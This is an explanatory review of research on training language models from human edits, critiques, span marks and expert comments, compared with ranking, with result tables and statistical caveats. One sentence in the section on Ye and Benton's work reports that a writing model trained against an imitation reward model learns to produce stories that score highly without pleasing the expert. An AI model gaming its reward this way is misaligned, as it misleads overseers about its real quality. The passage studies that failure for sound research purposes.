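An edit doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) gives a theory of how much a system can learn from imperfect edits. The system repeatedly presents a result, such as a machine translation, to a user, who returns a slightly better one. It never sees a score or the best possible answer.

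They measure the quality of the user's correction with a number α, between 0 and 1. Let U be the value of a response to the user, y the system's response, ȳ the user's improved version and y* the best possible response. A correction meets the standard if:

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α (U(y*) − U(y))

If the best possible answer to the learner driver is worth 10, the model's answer 4 and the edited version 5.5, the edit has closed a quarter of the gap, so α is 0.25. Another quantity, ξ, measures how far an edit falls short of the standard, so the theory also covers edits that make the response worse.

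The learning method is very simple. The system describes each response as a list of features and gives each feature a weight. After every correction, it adds the features of the improved version to the weights and subtracts those of its own response. As in DPO, whatever the two have in common cancels. Shivaswamy and Joachims then prove a limit on the average regret, which is how far the system's responses fall short of the best possible ones over T rounds:

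average regret ≤ (1 / αT) Σ ξₜ + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

R is an upper limit on the size of the feature lists, and ‖w*‖ is the size of the weights that describe what the user really values. If every edit meets the standard, the first term is zero and the second shrinks as edits accumulate, falling to a tenth with a hundred times as many edits. Halving α doubles the second term, so an editor who closes half as much of the gap needs four times as many edits for the same guarantee. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no method can improve on the 1/√T rate in general.

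The first term is the average amount by which edits fall short. If one edit in ten makes the text worse, collecting more edits of the same quality will not reduce that average. The proof assumes that a weighted sum of features captures what the user wants and that the system learns from each edit before producing its next response. Neither assumption holds for a language model trained on a large batch of edits, but the theory explains how a series of partial corrections can lead to responses better than any single correction.

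*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to language models. It focuses on people who edit a model's draft because they need the result, such as someone correcting an email before sending it, so nobody has to pay them. Developers can use these edits for SFT and DPO. They can also train a separate model to predict how much users will edit a response, then use reinforcement learning to reduce that amount.

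The analysis assumes that, for any two responses, users change the worse one into the better one more often than the reverse. The ratio of these two frequencies depends on how much more likely the better response is under an ideal model. The analysis also assumes that users have some chance, however small, of turning any draft into the ideal response. That chance determines how well SFT can work. If users usually fix only part of what is wrong, SFT trains the model to produce partly fixed text, and the guarantee leaves a gap that more data can't close.

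DPO's guarantee has no such gap, because an edit only has to improve on the draft. But DPO needs more edits when the original drafts and their edits cover too few of the responses the model might produce. Learning from the amount of editing has a similar weakness, and works best when that amount is easy to predict. Since no method is best in all conditions, Misra and colleagues propose two ways to combine them. One adds the SFT and DPO losses. The other trains several models, lets users edit their responses, and gradually favours the model whose responses need the least editing.

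They tested every method except the cost method, using emails and summaries written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the users. It received a hidden list of preferences, such as bullet points and brevity, and edited each response to match. A "strong" user applied the whole list, while a "weak" user applied only part of it each time. In the final test, a strong user edited each model's responses. The figures below show the amount of editing relative to the response's length, so lower is better. The column headings show which user supplied the training data.

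| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, SFT helped a lot when the editor fixed everything but hardly at all when the editor fixed only part, as the theory predicts. Adding the SFT and DPO losses worked far better than using either alone. On emails, the combined loss did no better than DPO alone, and clearly worse when the edits were partial. Choosing among trained models was rarely best but avoided the worst results. In one case, DPO made summaries worse than no training did, even after the researchers cut off text that the model had started to repeat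 endlessly.

Simulated users made it possible to collect 60,000 training examples, but they also made the problem easier because they edit according to a fixed list of preferences and never get tired. A real person sending a work email may leave a clumsy sentence alone because it is good enough, and the lack of an edit would then count as approval. Misra and colleagues list a study with real people as future work.

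### Training a model to edit

Wang and colleagues instead used their HelpSteer3 data to train one model to write critiques and another to edit responses using those critiques, so that the pair could improve a third model's responses. They recruited over 7,000 raters in more than 80 countries and regions. Three to five raters critiqued each response, and the researchers kept the three critiques that agreed most closely on how helpful the response was. After cleaning the data, they had critiques of 81,642 responses.

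There were far fewer edits (14,461), and separate groups of raters made them. The researchers excluded responses that needed a complete rewrite and also those that most raters had found "perfectly helpful", since an editor had nothing useful to change. The edits therefore teach a model how to improve a response of middling quality, but not how to fix a very bad one or when to leave a good one unchanged.

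Early in the project, many editors ignored the critiques and made whatever changes they thought were needed. Wang and colleagues sent this work back, and ended up with 3,274 responses that had both a bad edit and a good one. The bad edits shortened the text by 122 characters on average, perhaps because deleting is easier than writing, while the good ones lengthened it by 33. In the cases the researchers examined where an editor disagreed with a critique, the critique was right much more often, probably because editors had to fix any serious fault they admitted and the raters who wrote critiques did not.

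After its first stage of training, SFT on the good edits, the editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the critiques described clear faults. Human editors hadn't done this. Wang and colleagues suspect that the SFT loss caused it, because the loss counts every token and most tokens in an edited response are copied from the original. In the driving-test edit, a model that copied the advice would get 46 of the 55 words right.

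Reinforcement learning stopped the editing model from returning unchanged copies. The researchers trained a reward model to score good edits above both bad edits and unchanged copies, then trained the editing model against those scores. The rejected edits proved useful because they gave the reward model examples of what an editor shouldn't do.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues applied the system to responses from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, an NVIDIA model. They used Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts with a model judge. The scores date from early 2025 and are useful here only for comparing versions of the system:

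| System | Arena Hard score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 85.0 |
| With critiques and editing | 87.0 |
| With critiques and editing, no reinforcement learning | 86.4 |
| With editing but no critiques | 84.5 |

The version without critiques also had no reinforcement learning, so its score of 84.5 should be compared with the 86.4 for editing with critiques but without reinforcement learning. Editing without critiques did no better than leaving the response alone. But each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and the result was reversed on AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts. There the model alone scored 57.6, editing with critiques but without reinforcement learning scored 64.4, and editing without critiques scored 67.4. Critiques may help mainly when a response has faults that are hard to spot.

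The researchers also asked people to compare responses from the model alone with responses from a scaled-up system, which drafted several responses, generated more critiques and selected the best result. The participants judged the system's response better on 16 of the 44 usable prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Because the system also chose among several drafts, any improvement can't be attributed to editing alone.

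Finally, Wang and colleagues used the scaled-up system to produce responses to about 22,000 prompts and trained ordinary models on them with SFT. Nemotron's score on Arena Hard rose from 85.0 to 88.4, without any critiques or editing when it answered. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but much of that gain may have come from imitating a stronger model, since Nemotron had written the first drafts. The human editors' 14,461 corrections influenced these models only indirectly, through an editing model trained on those corrections.

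## When raters explain and the model rewrites

Wang and colleagues collected critiques of more than 80,000 responses, but they also needed people to write the edits that trained their editing model. Developers can do without human editors by having a rater say what is wrong with a response, having a language model revise it, and training on the revision. For Response A in the driving-test example, the rater might write, "Don't congratulate someone who has just failed. Open with a few words of sympathy," and the model would replace the first two sentences.

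The rater still has to notice the fault and describe it clearly, but doesn't have to write prose for a model to imitate. The revision is also in a model's own words, which may make it easier for a model to learn. But developers then depend on the model to follow the critique. It could leave the fault in place, or fix it and make the rest of the response worse.

### Imitation learning from language feedback

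Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tested this approach on summaries of Reddit posts. They wrote the critiques themselves, for 100 summaries by InstructGPT. For each summary, InstructGPT read the post, the summary and the critique, then wrote 20 revisions. A program chose the revision closest in meaning to the critique, because a critique often describes what the better text should contain. The researchers then used SFT to train GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone, without a critique.

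Human evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries 51% of the time over the ones Reddit users had written of their own posts. The figure was 44% for a model trained on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

The method needs a model that can act on a critique, and in 2022 few could. When the researchers asked GPT-3 models to remove up to three specific words from a sentence, the largest produced exactly the right result 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.7%.

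The follow-up was much bigger. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, hired experienced raters through the data company Surge AI to work on 5,000 posts. For each post, the same rater chose between two summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The study therefore compares ranking, critique and writing from scratch by the same people. They named the critique-based method imitation learning from language feedback, and now had a language model pick the revision that best followed the critique. The table gives the share of comparisons in which evaluators preferred each method's summary to a human-written one:

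| Method | Preferred to a human summary |
|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5% |
| SFT on the original model's summaries | 27.3% |
| SFT on the raters' own summaries | 28.9% |
| SFT on revisions based on critiques | 31.3% |
| SFT on revisions, plus a reward model trained on rankings | 50.8% |

The figure in the last row comes from a separate evaluation, in which the trained model wrote 64 summaries of each post and the reward model picked one. Even without the critiques, using the reward model to pick from 64 summaries by the original model beat every method that used SFT alone. Combining the critiques with the reward model worked better still, so a model seems to learn different things from rankings and critiques. But the combined method also used more human input than either alone, and it needs 64 drafts for every summary a user sees.

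GPT-3 learned at least as much from the revisions as from the raters' own summaries, although the raters' summaries were better. The raters' summaries addressed the main point of the critique 74% of the time, against 57% for the chosen revisions. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 could imitate the revisions more closely because they were easier for it to predict. But they had expected training on revisions to change the model less than training on the raters' summaries, and it changed the model more. The difference between 31.3% and 28.9% is also small, with a standard error of 1.7 points on each figure.

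Training with 100 critiques had succeeded earlier, but when hired raters wrote the critiques, the trained model did worse than the original. Scheurer and colleagues think this may be because their own critiques had often spelled out what the summary should include, while the raters' critiques were more varied. Choosing the revision closest in meaning to the critique, which had worked in 2022, was now no better than choosing at random. So even when the model does the rewriting, someone still needs the skill to write a critique it can use.

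Some of the improvement would have happened without a critique. When the researchers just asked the model to improve its summary, evaluators preferred the result to the original 59.4% of the time. A critique raised this to 63.9%, and choosing the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. The critique made more difference to the specific fault being criticized, which the model fixed 31% of the time without the critique and 50% of the time with it. Any experiment on critiques therefore needs a comparison with unaided revision, to separate the effect of the raters' critiques from improvements the model could have made alone.

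### Getting it right the first time

Training a model only on good revisions makes no use of the bad ones. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use reinforcement learning to train on both. The model answers, receives a critique and answers again, and both answers get a score. Ordinary reinforcement learning over the two turns made the model better at using critiques but barely improved its first answers, which are the ones users see.

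Their solution is to update the model as if it had written the revision straight away, without the first answer or the critique. The size of the update depends on:

advantage = score of the revision − average score of the first answers

Suppose 30% of the model's first answers to a puzzle are correct, and all of its revisions are correct. The formula compares each revision with the first answers, so each revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the model learns to give the revised answer on its first try. A failed revision would get −0.3, and the model would learn to avoid it. If the formula instead compared each revision with the other revisions, the advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the model would learn nothing. Song and colleagues also tried training the model to predict the critique. Both methods beat ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative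 writing.

A model can learn more from a critique than from a correct answer. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave a copy of a model extra information about a problem, then trained the original, which didn't have that information, to match the copy's output. When the extra information was a step-by-step critique of the model's own attempt, the model scored 5.27 percentage points higher than when it was a reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than with reinforcement learning on a right-or-wrong score. The critique changed the model's behaviour only at the tokens where its reasoning had failed.

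A reference solution is similar to a rater's rewrite, since both show a good answer without saying what was wrong with the model's, so the result gives some support to explaining over rewriting. But these problems had correct solutions, and in both studies a model wrote the critiques. A person checking a long chain of reasoning step by step would work slowly and miss things, and advice to a learner driver has no steps to check.

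### Span marks compared with ranking

CH-Wang and colleagues compared this division of labour directly with ranking. Their raters marked spans in long responses, and a model did the rewriting.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote two answers to each question. In a pilot, three raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked and explained why in their own words. The researchers sorted those explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four new raters then marked up the answers using this list and said which answer in each pair they preferred.

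Llama then revised its own answers using the rater's marks and reasons. It had to fix one disliked passage at a time, from the start of the answer to the end, and print the whole answer after each fix. An answer with five disliked passages therefore produced a chain of six versions, counting the original. A program rejected chains in which Llama had changed too much in one step, which left 277 chains with 1,303 steps.

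The chains can supply training pairs in several ways. A pair can consist of the original and the first revision, the original and the final version, or any two neighbouring versions. The researchers trained Llama on each kind of pair, and on ordinary pairs of ranked answers. Four people then compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, making 263 comparisons in all. A model judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The scores are Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert wins and losses into points:

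| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on final versions | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ranked pairs | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first revision | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final version | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighbouring versions, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring versions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The best model led the one trained on ranked pairs by 169 points, so human judges would be expected to prefer its answers about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81% of comparisons. The lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few prompts. With more data, the model judge's comparisons gave a lead of between 207 and 291 points. The differences among the last three rows are too small to mean much. Using all 1,303 steps instead of 277 added almost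 nothing, so one good revision of each answer may be enough.

Marking passages added only 9% to the time raters spent on a pair of answers, which rose from 419 seconds when they only ranked to 455 seconds with the full procedure. They made about ten highlights and ticked about forty boxes per pair, which is plausible in 36 extra seconds only if marking replaced some of the thinking that ranking already requires. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly point out that raters had to read a difficult question and two long answers before they could choose. Marking would probably add a larger percentage with short answers, which take less time to read.

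The raters agreed moderately about which answer was better (Fleiss' κ of 0.47) but hardly at all about which exact passages to mark or why. The researchers argue that the differences in marking aren't real disagreement, because nobody had asked the raters to mark every fault, and a rater might well accept another's marks. That is reasonable, but the researchers didn't check whether raters would accept them. If raters would reject many of each other's marks, the model is learning a mixture of individual tastes.

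The revision and ranking arms also differed in more than their data. The researchers ran SFT on the final versions before training on revision pairs, but the ranking arm had no SFT stage. SFT alone made no difference to the scores, though Berger and colleagues found that it can prepare a model to benefit from pairs. The loss differed too. The researchers tried several for each kind of data and kept the one that did best on separate validation data, which was DPO for ranked pairs and APO-down for everything else. DPO sometimes made the model's output collapse when the pairs were neighbouring versions, so anyone copying the method would need to choose the loss carefully.

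A more serious gap is that the experiment didn't test Llama revising its answers without the raters' marks. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues improved an earlier Llama model of the same size with revisions that no human had commented on, although a stronger model wrote them. Some of the gain over ranking could therefore come from training on pairs of original and revised answers, regardless of who chose the changes. The experiment provides decent evidence that marks and model revisions can beat ranking for a small model, but because no people rewrote answers, it doesn't show whether a skilled human editor would have done better than Llama.

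### Using reasons to train a judge

A critique can also improve the model that scores responses. Some reward models are judges that write a short comparison of two responses before naming the better one. Developers usually train these judges with reinforcement learning, rewarding them whenever they pick the response that raters preferred. Because there are only two options, a judge can often pick the preferred response for the wrong reasons.

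*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measures how often model judges choose the right response for flawed reasons, using the raters' critiques in HelpSteer3 as a reference. When the judges chose correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons were flawed 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 34%. In one example, a judge correctly preferred one of two explanations of the French Revolution because it was better organised, and called both accurate. The human critique said that the rejected one contained historical errors. Rewarding the judge for that choice also rewards the reasoning that missed those errors.

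Human critiques make such mistakes easier to detect. The researchers checked 49 of the judges' critiques by hand, then had GPT-5 mini assess the same ones. It was right 49% of the time using only its own knowledge, and 86% of the time when it could compare each critique's main points with those in a human critique.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turn human critiques into checklists. Of their 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 came with critiques from HelpSteer3 and the other 48,000 had only a label for the winner. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, condensed each human critique into a list of key points. The researchers trained one helper model to write such lists for new pairs, and another to check a judge's reasoning against them. The second helper labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and these counts give a score:

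score = 2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

Here m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. The checklist for the driving-test pair might contain three points: A's advice is specific, A's opening is insincere, and B gives almost no advice. A judge that matches the two points about advice but calls the opening warm scores 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. If it hadn't mentioned the opening, it would score 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, because a wrong reason lowers the score more than a missing one. The judge receives this score, multiplied by a weight, as a bonus only if it chooses the right response.

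The helpers also use the checklists when all of a judge's attempts at a pair are wrong. Those attempts earn the same reward, so the judge learns nothing from them. The helpers then show the judge which points it missed or got wrong, without revealing the winner, and let it try again.

The researchers tested the trained judges on seven benchmarks of human preference and correctness. A judge based on Qwen3-4B averaged 65.9% accuracy after training on labels alone and 69.2% with *EnGRICH*. The judge based on the larger Gemma3-12B averaged 67.4% and 70.3%. Accuracy rose as the number of human critiques increased from zero to 12,000 while the pairs and labels stayed the same.

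Most of the gain came from applying the raters' criteria to pairs they had not critiqued. When Li and colleagues used the checklists only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the larger judge averaged 67.4%, the same as with labels alone. Critiques on one pair in five were enough, which makes them cheaper to collect. Some of the gain may come from Qwen3.7-Max rather than the human critiques, because the main experiments did not test checklists it wrote without seeing those critiques.

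The improved judges also helped train other models. The researchers used each version of the Gemma judge to score responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct during reinforcement learning. The model's score on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard rose from 15.2 before training to 19.2 with the label-only judge and 21.4 with *EnGRICH*. No human critic edited these responses, and the model was never given the raters' words.

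### When one expert can't read everything

For some tasks, only a few people can give good feedback, and they can't read the huge number of responses that reinforcement learning produces. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to train a model with only a small amount of expert feedback. A small model, Qwen3-8B, learned to write stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for the expert, writing detailed comments on a story and scoring it. A second copy of Qwen3-8B learned to imitate the expert's grading and acted as the reward model.

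Training against any such imitation eventually goes wrong, because the writing model learns to produce stories that the reward model scores highly but the expert does not. The researchers therefore collected new comments on the latest stories every few hundred steps and updated the reward model. They compared their method with training a model on the expert's grades for every story. With the most feedback, their method matched that model's improvement using a third as many expert assessments. It achieved about 80% of the improvement with as few as a twentieth as many. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for AI safety experiments and matched the full improvement with a tenth as many assessments.

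A reward model trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the largest version, began to fail within 200 steps of every update, while the one trained on both comments and scores lasted much longer. In a smaller test, the reward model learned as much from comments alone as from comments with scores. A human expert might therefore be able to skip the scoring, which many people find harder to do consistently than saying what they think.

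Using a model as the expert avoids some of the difficulties of using people, though. Even the smallest successful version for stories began with 3,000 sets of comments and needed 1,500 more at each update, which would be a huge and tedious job for a person. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100, but human experts may also disagree with each other in ways that one model doesn't. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

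Raters can supply reasons with much less writing. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had people make 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. In some conditions, a program guessed three reasons for each choice, such as a liking for emotional depth, and the participant confirmed or corrected them. These reasons address the ambiguity of a ranking, which doesn't show whether a rater was judging Response A's advice or its congratulation. For moral dilemmas, removing wrong guesses improved predictions of the person's other choices by 4.5 percentage points, and regrading the guesses on a five-level scale improved predictions by 2.3 points. For films, removing wrong guesses didn't help, and regrading added 2.6 points.

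The benefit was greatest after a few choices and faded as participants made more. They also preferred the summaries of their film tastes that used their corrections, even when the corrections hadn't improved the predictions. People's approval of a summary is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned from their corrections. The study modelled each person separately, whereas a company training a chat assistant has rankings from many raters, so it may gain less from each reason a rater gives.

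### When the judge prefers the unfixed response

Most of these experiments used a model to judge whether feedback had improved a response. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that such a judge can miss what the feedback improved. They collected complaints from users' real conversations with chatbots, such as "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday", and had a model revise each faulty response, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint and picked the better one overall.

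| Result on real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash revising | Qwen3-8B revising |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint fixed, without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Complaint fixed, with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision without feedback | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge preferred the revision with feedback | 32.5% | 35.0% |

When both revisions fix the fault, the judge may be right to prefer the unaided one, since it may be better in other ways. So the researchers looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault. There were 215 such cases for Gemini 3 Flash, and the judge chose the fixed response in 34% of them and the unfixed one in 63%. For Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the fixed response 54% of the time.

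Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted errors in good responses, such as by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. The judge preferred the original to the damaged version at least 96% of the time, so it could evidently spot these errors when nothing else differed. Gemini 3 Flash then revised the damaged responses with and without feedback. When only the revision with feedback fixed the error, the judge preferred it just 55% of the time. Revisions with feedback made more changes to the substance, while those without it made more changes to wording and layout, which the judge seems to have rewarded.

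The judge also did worse on errors that a model couldn't fix without help. Acting as judge, Gemini 3 Flash picked the repaired response 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error itself, and 72% when it had needed feedback. A model that can't find a fault when revising often can't find it when judging either. A model judge is therefore likely to undervalue human feedback on these faults, where it is most useful.

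These figures depend on a single model, which both compared the revisions and decided which complaints had been fixed. People who checked those decisions agreed with them well on the planted errors (Cohen's κ of 0.81) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24), so the 34% figure is much less reliable than the 55%. The researchers also removed about half of the real complaints for reflecting one user's wishes, such as a vegan pasta recipe, and the planted errors were mistakes of fact or logic. The study therefore provides little evidence on complaints about tone. The researchers didn't train any models on the revisions.

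Even so, when a revision made with feedback loses to an unaided one before a model judge, that is weak evidence that the feedback didn't help. This bias may partly explain why editing without critiques beat editing with them in Wang and colleagues' AlpacaEval scores. It is less of a concern for CH-Wang and colleagues, whose human judges ranked the training methods in almost the same order as their model judge did.

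Human comparisons are not an easy replacement. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried them on a small scale, people struggled to track small details in long responses on unfamiliar subjects. It is easier to check whether the response still has the fault the rater named. By itself, that check favours feedback, because the model was given the complaint before it wrote the revision. Evaluators also need to check whether the revision made anything else worse.

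Developers who train a model on the revisions should ask both questions about its answers to new prompts. To test whether training fixed the complaint about Response A, they could give the model messages from people who have failed an exam or lost a job, count how many answers still open with congratulations, and separately check that the advice is as good as before.

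## What skill editing takes and whether raters have it

When raters edit, their own sentences become training data, and those sentences may be worse than the model's. The main argument for asking raters only to rank is that people can recognise better writing than they can produce.

### Meta's case for ranking

Meta made this argument in *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on the models of that name. Many of the researchers at first preferred written answers because the model can learn from every word. They set aside millions of examples from outside datasets, many of which they found too uniform or too poor, and collected 27,540 mostly new ones. They then compared 180 handwritten answers with the output of the model trained by supervised fine-tuning, and were surprised to find that the model's answers were often as good. Meta shifted its effort towards ranking and collected more than 1.4 million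 comparisons.

According to the paper, even proficient writers vary a lot, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model the whole range, including the worst answers. The model's performance is also "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". If the writers produce answers worth between 4 and 9 out of 10, SFT trains the model to write across that range. Raters who rank can steer it away from the 4s and towards a 10 if it ever produces one. The paper compares judging answers better than one could write to appreciating art without being an accomplished artist.

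Meta found that the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared over successive versions of Llama 2-Chat. The claim that annotators' writing skill limits a model trained on their answers is an inference, because the models trained on rankings had already been through supervised fine-tuning and drew on far more human judgements.

Raters' ability to judge has limits too. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched raters' choices on 81% of the helpfulness pairs in which they had called one response "significantly better", but on only 55% of those they had marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Raters also agreed with each other less on close pairs, and more comparisons are likely to be close as models improve. Lack of knowledge can also be a problem. Someone who has never studied law may prefer the more confident of two explanations of a contract, regardless of which is right. Judging is much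 easier than writing when the responses differ in tone or clarity, but hardly easier when a rater needs the same knowledge to see the difference as to write the answer.

### Improving a better writer's draft

Meta's ceiling applies to answers that people write from scratch. An editor starts with the model's draft and may need to improve only one passage. Copy editors routinely improve the work of authors who write better than they do. In the driving-test example, the editor who replaced the congratulation didn't have to think of comparing marking sheets or booking a mock test, because the draft already included both suggestions. An editor whose own answer would have scored 6 out of 10 might raise a draft from 8 to 8.5.

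The edit might also be worth 7.5, like the ones Wang and colleagues sent back. But a developer can show the original and the edit to another rater, without saying which is which, and ask which is better. This check relies on the rater's ability to compare two responses, which is also what makes ranking attractive.

Checking edits helps even when the checkers make some mistakes. Suppose 75 of every 100 edits improve the response and checkers are right 80% of the time. They will approve 60 of the good edits and 5 of the bad ones, so 92% of the approved edits are improvements. The developer loses 15 good edits, which is a real waste when each took several minutes to write, but can reduce the loss by asking a third person to look at the rejected edits. The developer can still use the edits that made the response worse as the losing half of a preference pair.

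*Llama 2* describes ways of collecting feedback other than ranking as worth considering in future. A year later, Meta's raters were also editing the responses they had just chosen, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

As models come to write better than most raters, answers that ordinary raters write from scratch lose their value first. Edits stay useful for longer, because a person can spot a flaw in a response they couldn't have written. But the developer may have to replace SFT on the edited text with a loss such as APO-down.

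Eventually a rater may have nothing to correct on ordinary subjects. Specialists can still improve responses where they know something the model doesn't, or where it has learned a common mistake. A driving instructor might object to the last line of Response A, "Rebook when you can pass the mock", because local test centres are full for months and a learner who waits will lose half a year. The instructor would tell the user to book now and move the date if necessary. A general rater would probably approve the original line, and so would a second one acting as a checker. So another specialist needs to check a specialist's edits, at least where they depend on specialist knowledge.

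### The habits an editor leaves in

An editor who has read a draft tends to stay close to it, even where they would have written something quite different without it. This is called anchoring. Machine translation offers good evidence of it, because translators often correct a machine's output to save time instead of translating from scratch.

Toral's *Post-editese* (2019) compared corrected machine translations with translations that people wrote from scratch, using three datasets that covered five translation directions. The corrected translations used simpler and more standardised language, and kept more traces of the source language, such as phrasing that is natural in the original but not in the translation. Translated text of any kind tends to have these features to some degree. The translators had presumably fixed the errors but left acceptable phrasing that they wouldn't have chosen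 themselves.

A chatbot's answer has no source text in another language, so only part of this applies. But the driving-test example shows how the same thing could happen. The editor's version keeps the structure of Response A, a series of instructions that ends with rebooking. Each instruction is sensible, so the editor has no obvious reason to change it. The rewrite gives different advice depending on whether the same fault turned up in all three tests. An editor working through the draft sentence by sentence would be unlikely to arrive at that structure.

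Newer research on people who write with a model's help suggests the same. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Padmakumar and He in which such help made different people's texts more alike in vocabulary and content. Those people were writing their own texts rather than correcting a model's, so the study is only indirect evidence about raters.

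How much anchoring matters depends on how the developer uses the edits. Habits that the original and the edit share largely cancel out in a preference pair, but SFT reinforces them. A second rater's blind check can't reveal these habits because both versions have them. If every response opens by restating the question and every editor leaves that in, the edits won't teach the model to stop doing it.

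Developers could have raters answer a small share of prompts without seeing the model's draft, then compare those answers with edited ones. If a habit is common in the edited answers but rare in the fresh ones, developers might add instructions about it for editors. The fresh answers wouldn't need to be good enough to train on.

### An experiment with designers

The most direct test of whether skilled people give better feedback by editing than by ranking involved designers rather than writers. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, recruited 21 professional designers at Apple, where the researchers work. The designers, who had between 2 and more than 30 years of experience, gave feedback on app and web screens coded by an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder. The model made 32 screens for each description, and a program kept the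 eight it scored highest, which removed most of the obviously bad ones.

Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks, in random order:

- choosing the better of two screens
- typing comments on a screen
- sketching over a screen, by drawing boxes or points and attaching a short note to each
- revising a screen in the design software they use at work

These closely match ranking, critiques, span marks and edits. When designers commented or sketched, a language model changed the code to follow their notes, and the researchers paired the new screen with the old one.

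Six of the researchers then picked the better screen in pairs from all four tasks, without knowing which task a pair came from or which screen the designer had favoured. The researchers also trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to train Qwen2.5-Coder. The same six compared the resulting models' screens without knowing which model had made them.

| Task | Items collected in the same time | Researchers agreed with designer | Effect of training |
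|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of the six models compared |
| Commenting | 152 | 57.3% | Little or no benefit |
| Sketching | 181 | 63.6% | Best of the six |
| Revising | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the untrained model |

Designers spent the same amount of time on each kind of task, so the comparison is fair to ranking, which produced over 16 times as many items as revising. The extra data didn't make up for the noise in the rankings. Sketching did better than revising in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to sketching producing nearly three times as much data.

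Researchers and designers agreed 49.2% of the time in the ranking task, about the rate expected by chance, and 76.1% of the time on revised pairs. Some of that gap exists because the revised pairs were easier to judge. In the ranking task, they chose between two screens that had both passed the filter, whereas a designer revising a screen deliberately creates a difference. Easier pairs are better for training because they give clearer labels, but the higher agreement doesn't show that designers have more consistent taste when they edit.

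A blind check of revisions can also work well. Experts who didn't know which screen was the revision preferred it 76.1% of the time. In the remaining quarter or so, they preferred the original to a version that a professional had spent an average of three and a half minutes improving. Some of those revisions probably made the screen worse, and some were probably a matter of taste. Ranking took these designers about 12.5 seconds, so checking a revision would add only about 6% to the time spent on it.

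The difference between commenting and sketching fits Scheurer and colleagues' finding that a critique of a summary helps only if a model can act on it. Comments tended to be general, such as "the screen has poor information hierarchy". Notes on a sketch were about half as long and referred to one spot, such as "make this text larger". The designers also wrote more of them, 2.7 per screen against 1.9 comments. With just 181 marked-up screens, the reward model also improved two other open models. The judges preferred screens from one of these, the improved Qwen3-Coder, to those from GPT-5, a much larger model and one of the leading ones at the time.

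The 405 comparisons were spread over 15 pairings of models, so each pairing had only about 27, and the standard error on its win rate is about 10 points. The judges were also members of the research team. The order in the table is therefore less certain than it looks, although the training results broadly follow the agreement rates.

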